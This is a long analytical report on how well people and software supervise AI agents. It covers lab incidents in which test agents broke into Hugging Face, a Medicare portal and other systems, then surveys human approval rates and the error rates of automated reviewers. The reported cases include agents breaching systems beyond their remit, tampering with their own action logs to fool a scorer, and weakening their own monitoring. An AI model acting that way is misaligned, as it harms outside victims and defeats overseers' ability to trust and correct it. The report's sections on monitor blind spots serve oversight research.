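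The estimate also covers only the page, not how staff would have responded to it. The 27 June alert reached people two weeks before the break-in, and they let the test continue. It would help to know how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised that week.

Monitoring also requires accurate records. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes METR and Redwood's finding that the agents ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Their main aim was to get the test's automatic scorer to accept their solutions as honest. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. That depended on keeping those logs where the agents couldn't change them.

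OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model used ChatGPT's harness and instructions.

Even a 100-fold reduction may leave some incidents when a laboratory runs enough agents. In an invented example, 5% of runs would tamper with their surroundings under the test harness, and 0.05% under the production one. Over 10,000 runs, the expected number of cases falls from

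10,000 × 0.05 = 500 to 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5

Five is far better than 500, but in the Hugging Face incident one agent's discovery could quickly reach hundreds of others through the message board. OpenAI's figure is also the best result from preliminary experiments the company designed after the incident.

A laboratory can't simply run every test in the production harness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The company could still tell the agents more clearly where to stop, which might reduce the trouble without hiding their abilities.

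### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in training or testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, the system pages responders at any hour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

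On 27 June, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the test running, but the alert was accurate. If responders had received a severe alert at 12:03 on 19 July, they would have had to pause the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

But the rule applies only if a person or software has classed the alert as severe. An alert about unusual network activity, like the one in June, might not have qualified. OpenAI is defining which behaviour calls for which response, who must respond, who can stop a run and who must approve a restart. Clear responsibility for restarts might have changed what happened on 7 July.

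The pause still depends on people. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. It is also building tools that can find and halt tests by type, because an earlier shutdown was incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July they found another version still in use and shut it down.

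### The Medicare portal

OpenAI found another break-in when it searched through billions of old training and test runs. On 19 June 2026, an internal agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

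According to documents tabled in the Australian parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the responsible agency, 29 days later, on 10 September. It used an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff there didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

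The total from the break-in to the prime minister's office was 92 days:

54 + 29 + 9 = 92

Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 54. The next 29 passed after OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. Some checking was reasonable after such a large search, but OpenAI didn't need to finish investigating before giving a first warning. It had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay in disclosure. His criticism seems fair, although the government's own staff added to the delay.

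Another OpenAI incident, in which agents hijacked a German wiki, became public in September. Fortune (2026) reports that US congressman Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a lab's silence means it has found nothing.

### Anthropic's four incidents

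OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic started the review on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and identified three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these incidents, described earlier, Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation but could reach the real internet. The earliest dated from April.

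The evidence had been in the logs for about three months, and Anthropic found it within two days of starting to look, so most of the delay came from not looking. The first two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins either. Automatic checks at PyPI, a public software library, worked faster. They removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

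The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person or a live monitor would have had time to step in. Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs as they came in would have revealed the problem sooner. It later told CTech that it had live monitoring, but that the monitoring was not prepared for the threat because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into somebody else's systems and read one person's private information. A simple alarm triggered by repeated attempts to stop might have caught this case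 in January, without anyone having to judge whether the agent was doing harm.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other incident as serious. A person spending one minute on each of these would need more than 17 years without a break, so a search on this scale has to rely on software, which can miss things.

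The company also tested its new monitors on the first three incidents and reported a failure. The live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reads the logs afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Outsiders can learn more from this result than from an estimate that reports only a success, because it identifies a weakness that the next agent could have too.

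| Incident | Time before the laboratory found out | How it found out | Time before it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | An alert about later activity, then matching credentials | Same day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | A search of old runs | At least 29 more days |
| Anthropic's first three | About 3 months for the earliest | A search of old runs | 3 more days |
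| Anthropic's fourth | About 7 months | Collecting records for METR | No published date |

The table can include only incidents that somebody found. Any undiscovered incidents have already gone unnoticed for longer than the ones found fastest, so the typical delay may be longer than the table shows.

Other laboratories have had similar trouble, though less is public about the timing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI has said that one of its models entered a real website in a separate case, again because of a misconfiguration in a test by Irregular, which also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given the model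 internet access deliberately rather than through a misconfiguration.

### Whether it matters that these were tests

Both companies point out that the agents were not customer products. The agents ran without the usual safeguards, and in most cases they had been instructed to break into something. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its first three cases, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

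This is a good objection to using the incidents to estimate how often customers' agents misbehave. An agent with a customer's permission to issue refunds and a production harness around it is in a very different position from a prototype that is told to hack a computer and can't solve the task any other way.

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking exercises. The Medicare agent was researching health spending, and one of the earliest warning signs at OpenAI came from an agent trying to complete a spreadsheet. Anthropic has since tested its models on simulated software and data jobs that they could not finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The newest model's result is encouraging, although it comes from a simulation.

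The objection is much weaker when applied to the delays. An agent with fewer safeguards needs closer watching, because its mistakes are more likely to reach other people's systems. These companies had also built the models, kept the logs and employed security staff, so most businesses that use agents would be worse equipped to investigate.

People noticed much sooner when something broke. OpenAI responded to the 4 July outage within a day, and Crane knew almost at once that his database was gone. Break-ins that caused no visible failure took between nine days and seven months to find. An organisation that reviews its agent only after a visible failure would probably miss such a break-in unless the victim complained.

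## Can people supervise agents well enough?

When a security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's agents on 27 June, people read it and let the test continue. Most plans for supervising an agent also depend on a person to review something and decide whether to step in. Researchers have begun to measure how well people do this, mostly in programming. People do poorly when they must approve a long run of harmless actions or find a mistake without being alerted to it.

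### How supervision changes with experience

The largest dataset comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software that calls Anthropic's models. The researchers could not read the conversations because of privacy rules, so they used Claude to classify them, for example by why a user had interrupted.

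People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code used full auto-approve about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between a user's instruction and its next stop, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

Both figures can rise because a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt a bad command instead of refusing it. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 turns out of 100. A new user might refuse five of these at a prompt and interrupt the other five, while an experienced user interrupts nine and misses one. But if the experienced user sets harder jobs and the agent goes wrong in 20 turns, the same 9% interruption rate means the user missed 11 mistakes.

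Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which seems fair, but users mostly weren't interrupting to prevent harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is a dangerous action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

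The trend has other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some of the change may only reflect people finding the setting they had wanted all along. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

People supervised agents less on harder tasks. In the data from other companies' software, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

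### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic has published two figures for how often Claude Code's users accept permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives 93%, and the August announcement quoted earlier gives 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

Neither figure proves that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more suggestive of carelessness in approving requests, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Many users avoid permission prompts altogether, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

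Anthropic had a research company test whether 1,053 paid testers would catch a dangerous request. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

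There were too many testers for chance to explain a result this low, but it might be explained by the test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. Testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so some of the decline may reflect who was answering rather than fatigue. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the automated check its default. Willison (2026), a programmer who often writes about the security of agents, accepts that people tire of confirming things but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. Engineers guarding their own systems could reject dangerous commands several times as often as the testers did and still approve most of them.

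### Bainbridge's irony

People had trouble supervising automated systems long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automated plants give a job to a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice than before and faces harder cases.

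Psychologists have since described automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking independently. It produces errors of omission, where people do nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its advice against the evidence. A clerk at the shop makes an error of omission if she overlooks a fraudulent refund because the agent didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she approves a refund the agent recommends even though the customer's photograph shows a different kettle. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research that found training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

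Attention is a separate difficulty, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions an hour and one in 1,000 is harmful. The expected number of harmful actions is

200 × 0.001 = 0.2 an hour

or one every five hours, among 999 harmless ones. A reviewer who approves each action has 18 seconds for it. On about one eight-hour day in five (0.999¹⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.20), she will see nothing harmful at all, so a day of careful reading and a day of clicking will have had the same result.

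In a 40-hour week she sees 8,000 actions, of which about eight are harmful. At the testers' average rate, she would stop one of the eight. Suppose she does much better and stops four, but also wrongly stops 1% of the harmless actions. She then interrupts the agent about 84 times a week, and about 80 are mistakes. Her colleagues will probably complain about the mistaken ones, and she can reduce the complaints by approving more actions.

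### Mistakes that nothing points out

People have more time when they review finished work than when they approve single commands, but they still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the fault. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

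Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They were often confident even when they failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases they missed. Time spent was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed.

Skill in the underlying work seemed to help. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

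A visible failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, the reviewer in the example above has little chance of catching a harmful action, since she handles hundreds of harmless ones in between.

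The experiment was easier than real supervision in that two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, but harder in that participants hadn't written the surrounding code and had no stake in it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes experiments on oversight for mostly using artificial checking tasks like these.

Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. Of the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't, possibly because they use agents in more adventurous ways. Developers reported their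 own habits in this survey, and they may review less carefully than they say.

### When the work doubles

When a company gives its programmers agents, its reviewers have more code to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI, but can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

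The share of changes that were later reverted (undone) did not rise. Over the same period, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

The total number of pull requests had also grown to 3.1 times its starting level, so the percentages understate the change. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, of which about 99 had none, so the number of unreviewed pull requests had risen about ninefold.

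This company isn't unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across code from 224 organisations, people usually reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes people make with AI in open-source projects are closed without any explicit review.

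The missing reviews may have mattered even though the revert rate stayed flat. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Many faults go unnoticed for months, and AI's share of the company's changes grew fastest in the last part of the study. He and colleagues warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that is becoming hard to maintain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or difficult to maintain over time. He and colleagues also found that bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but they couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or newly introduced by AI.

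Reverts also miss harmful actions that leave no trace in the code. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a single command, and there was no pull request to revert.

Still, the result counts against the most pessimistic predictions, because quality did not collapse even though human scrutiny fell sharply. Automated reviewers may have made up the difference, or much of the earlier human review may never have caught the faults that lead to reverts, but the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

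### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's irony to agents. They argue that supervising an agent damages the abilities that supervision requires, because the user stops practising the work and loses track of what the agent is doing. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers count approvals as successes and train on them, so tired reviewers teach the next model to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

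Their remedies are for both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them. The remedies might apply to the refund agent as follows.

| Type of remedy | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The clerk records her own decision before she sees the agent's |
| Choice of decisions | The agent pays small refunds alone and groups related cases for review |
| Monitoring the reviewer | The shop plants bad refunds and counts how many she stops |
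| Training and practice | She handles some complaints each week without the agent |
| Workload | She takes breaks and swaps duties with colleagues |
| Job design | Her bonus doesn't depend on how many refunds she approves |

Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that tired people don't read explanations closely and that an explanation can increase misplaced trust. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on the preferences of inattentive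 users may make the problem worse.

Some of these claims have better evidence than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention within a session, with the reservations above. The better results of advanced programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fit the claim that overseers need skill in the work itself. The claim that months of supervising agents destroys that skill has the least direct support. Much of the research the paper cites is about other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their remedies as a package, and they acknowledge that users may dislike tools that make them think harder. The practice sessions and breaks also take up working time.

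### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

Green argues that a reviewer who can't do the job may be worse than none, because having one makes a bad system acceptable. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, meaning a person's judgement at the moment of each decision. He found little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies rely on. The policies give officials a false sense of security and shift the blame for errors from those who chose the system to those who operate it.

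Green gives the example of a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a mistaken facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have checked further, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible. He argues that if an organisation trusts a system only because people will override it often, it should improve the system or stop using it.

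The same thing could happen at the shop. If a clerk clicks through 200 refunds an hour, the owner can tell customers that a person checks every payment, and can discipline the clerk when one goes wrong. The owner would also have less reason to fix the agent or cap its refunds.

Green's examples come from courts, police forces and welfare offices, and they predate today's agents by years. Some of his objections apply less to the shop, because a clerk can usually tell from the order record whether a refund was correct, whereas people disagree about what makes a criminal sentence just.

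The main reply to Green is that checks can work if an organisation puts them in better places. He partly agrees, citing evidence that people use an algorithm's advice better if they reach a preliminary decision first, and an evaluation in which staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets, though this may only mean that careful people both inspect diffs and refuse risky requests.

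Sending people fewer and riskier cases also changes the arithmetic. Suppose software passes 20 of the agent's 200 hourly actions to the reviewer, and those 20 include 90% of the harmful ones. She now has three minutes for each instead of 18 seconds, and about one in 111 is harmful instead of one in 1,000. If she catches half of the harmful actions she sees, the overall catch rate is

0.9 × 0.5 = 45%

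The other 10% of harmful actions never reach her, so the gain depends on how well the software sorts actions. It also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems with almost equal accuracy. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this position, since it sells an agent that is more useful with fewer interruptions, but its experiment and Green's review both suggest it is right about blanket approval. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

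Green and Anthropic differ more on the burden of proof. Anthropic thinks it is too early to prescribe particular forms of oversight. Green would require a government agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it adopts a system for high-stakes decisions, and would then put that evidence to public review. A shop doesn't need a public review, but it could still test its oversight first. Before relying on a manager to approve refunds above 500 dollars, it could mix 30 bad requests into her real ones over a month, with the payment tool set to discard them. If she approved 25 of the 30, the shop would do better to lower the agent's refund limit than to rely on her approval.

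## How do organisations keep agents under watch in practice?

People are poor at approving long runs of mostly harmless actions, so one solution is to keep the runs short. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Agents in Production* that many organisations with working agents did this in 2025. Between April and November that year, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 other systems, all live or in a pilot. Since then, agents have gained more power to change things, and the makers of the main coding agents have begun handing the approval of actions to software.

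### Short runs and fixed routes

Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had also fixed the order of the work. One agent that handles insurance claims always looks up the patient's coverage, then considers whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides only how to carry out each stage. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems.

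Teams also limited agents' access, and six made it read-only. For example, an agent that investigates faults in an online service writes a report and proposes a repair, and an engineer decides whether to carry it out. Just over half of the surveyed systems served the organisation's own employees. Interviewed teams said they started with employees because mistakes did less harm and colleagues were available to correct them.

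Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check whether the agent's work was correct, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside a person. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark and depended on user feedback, live monitoring and comparisons between versions. Several had tried to build tests and found it slow, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling examples. The insurance team often learns of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval is late. For teams like these, supervision after release partly replaces tests they couldn't write beforehand.

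Some teams keep an old model running beside its replacement because they built their instructions and checks around the old model's behaviour, and the new one breaks the workflow. This protects a working agent, but the team then has to maintain two versions.

The ten-step figure doesn't show that anybody is checking the agent's work. An agent that answers an employee's question in four steps and stops has a short run, even if the employee barely reads the answer. The shop's refund agent can look up an order and pay the customer in two steps. A short run does limit how far an error can spread before the agent stops.

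The sample also has limits. Many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers looked for agents that had reached users, so the study provides little evidence about agents that organisations abandoned. Every survey question was optional, and 31 people answered the one about evaluation. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share relying on human judgement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

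### More power, much the same checks

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in November and December 2025, found that 89% of organisations had some way of seeing what their agents did, and 62% could inspect each step. Only 37% evaluated agents on live work. Among organisations already using agents, 45% did so, and 23% did no evaluation at all. Many more organisations could therefore look up what an agent had done than regularly checked whether it was right. LangChain sells software for watching agents, so its respondents may well be better equipped than most.

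The biggest change by 2026 was in what agents were allowed to do. Yaron (2026), in *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, reports on a survey of 1,048 people who build with AI. Among those building with agents, the share whose agents could change data rose from 52% to 89% in a year. The use of agents had also roughly doubled, to 95% of respondents, which Yaron thinks seems high. Together these figures put agents that can change data in the hands of

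0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 85%

of respondents, up from about a quarter. Different people answered each year and the sample leans towards enthusiasts, but a rise this large is unlikely to be entirely an accident of sampling. The read-only agent of 2025 seems to be getting rarer.

Human approval and limits on permissions were still the most common controls, and informal review was still the most common way to evaluate an agent.

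### One agent's operating cycle

The refund agent's owner could build a cycle from the practices that teams report, starting with a written description of the job. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, recommends a contract for each run that covers the goal, permissions, budget, stopping point and person to call. The contract also specifies evidence of success that doesn't come from the agent. For a refund, that would be the payment company's record.

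In a shop, for example, the agent starts with little autonomy, drafting refunds for a clerk to send. This takes the clerk's time, but it gives the shop a record of every draft she disagreed with. If she seldom disagrees, and spot checks show that she reads the drafts, the shop can let the agent pay small refunds itself.

The shop then tries the agent on a small share of complaints. If the shop gets 400 complaints a day and gives the agent 5% of them, the agent handles 20 a day, so even a very bad version can't do much damage. But a small trial, like a small weekly test, is slow to reveal a moderately bad version. If wrong refunds rose from 1% of cases to 2%, the shop should expect only about three extra in two weeks. A larger trial would reveal the fault sooner but expose more customers to it.

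Throughout, the software logs each action, what the agent had read, and which version of the model and instructions it was using. When users complained that Anthropic's Claude Research missed easy-to-find information, engineers couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search terms, poor sources or a broken tool. Ge and colleagues recount that the engineers found the causes only after they began recording the agent's steps. Such logs can be sensitive, since 69% of the surveyed systems that reported how they handle data retrieve confidential information.

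Nobody at the shop can read the whole log, so staff review a sample. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a language model score its confidence in each of the agent's answers. Experts see the low-scoring answers and a random selection of the high-scoring ones. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 refunds a week, the judge sends 100 of them to staff, and staff also check 45 of the other 900. If 1% of those 900 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one in a week's sample is

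1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36%

That is too low to protect individual customers. Over several months, though, the random checks would show staff how often the judge wrongly gives a high score, which they could not learn from the low-scoring cases alone.

Each failure then becomes a test. Teams in several industries start with a small set of questions with agreed answers and add cases from real use once an expert has checked them. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a kettle, the shop stores the complaint, the order record and the correct decision, and runs the case against every later version. These tests show whether old failures have come back, but the shop still needs a fresh random sample to estimate the overall failure rate.

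An update goes through the same stages. The new version takes the tests, then drafts refunds, then handles 5% of complaints, then more, while the old version stays ready to take over. Switching back to the old version doesn't recover money that the new one paid out. Any false notes in shared memory also remain, unless the shop can restore a copy of the memory saved before the update.

### How software decides what to allow

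A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and stopping it every ten steps for approval would defeat much of its purpose. Developers have therefore built automated reviewers that answer permission prompts in the user's place. These reviewers, like the automated monitors that raise alarms, work only where someone has installed them. OpenAI had not installed its monitors on the tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Agents have also sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a monitor should run where the agent cannot change it.

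Claude Code's reviewer is called auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor have started in this mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. Actions that only read, such as searching files, go ahead. Edits to files within the project also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them.

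The classifier works in two stages. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model then reasons before deciding. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want those to lead the classifier to a bad decision. More than twenty default rules describe what to block. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that hits a login error and searches other files for a token, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

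OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, each of the 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer can pass a risky action if the user has clearly authorised it (OpenAI, *running codex safely*), and a business can adapt the reviewer's policy to its own rules (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

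| Reviewer | Test material | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | Real sessions of Anthropic staff | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | Real sessions of Anthropic staff | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Codex | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% | 0.9%, measured on real requests that users had approved |
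| Codex | Invented cases of hostile instructions in what the agent reads | 0.7% | As above |
| Claude Code, outside test | Deliberately vague requests | 81% | 19.8% |

These rates don't support a ranking of the products, since each comes from different material. The 17% is based on only 52 harmful actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Codex's 0.7% covers three kinds of attack, and including deletions and data tampering raises it to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra missed actions too minor to block, and they say their reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

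*Measuring the Permission Gate*, a test from outside Anthropic, uses requests that make the user's aim clear but don't specify how much the agent may act on. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode let through 115 of the test's 142 actions that went too far. Some of these actions belonged to the tiers that skip the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70% of the rest. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the researchers chose cases that were hard to judge. It also fits Anthropic's report that, in most misses, the classifier recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. A user who types "clean up the old branches" may well not realise that the request is ambiguous.

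Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since that test, after Apollo Research attacked it with invented cases. Apollo then tried new attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened reviewer caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Across all the old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

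Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, they also don't give the risk of an ordinary session in either mode. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, in which both reviewers judged the same commands.

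*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approvals as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Auto mode fits this recommendation only loosely. Anthropic tested the reviewer before making it the default, but a new user's agent has the same freedom in its first session as in its hundredth, whatever the project.

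### Ten thousand false alarms

A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions there are 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 95. It also raises

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

false alarms. In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

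P(harmful | alarm) = dp / (dp + a(1 − p))

which here is 0.94%, or about one alarm in 106. At three minutes each, the alarms would take a person more than 500 hours to check. Before long she would probably start dismissing them, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved their prompts.

Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are genuine, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful actions would still raise the same 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 harmless actions to about 1 in 10,500.

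The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the agent does something harmful. If one action in 100 were harmful, about half of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. As agents get safer, a larger share of alarms are false, and staff who have learned to ignore them may miss a real one.

### Fewer alarms, and what they cost

One remedy is to check each alarm again before a person sees it. At Anthropic's published rates, auto mode's first stage alone would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful actions in the same million and raise about 85,000 false alarms. Rechecking those alarms in the second stage would cut the false ones by 95%, to about 4,000, but auto mode would then catch only 83 of the harmful actions.

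Adding more stages would have the same drawback, because each stage can let a real danger through by mistake. Stages that run on the same model may also have the same faults, as Claudius and its chief executive did. Both stages of auto mode run on one model and receive almost identical instructions, so the second may repeat the first's mistakes about what the user allowed.

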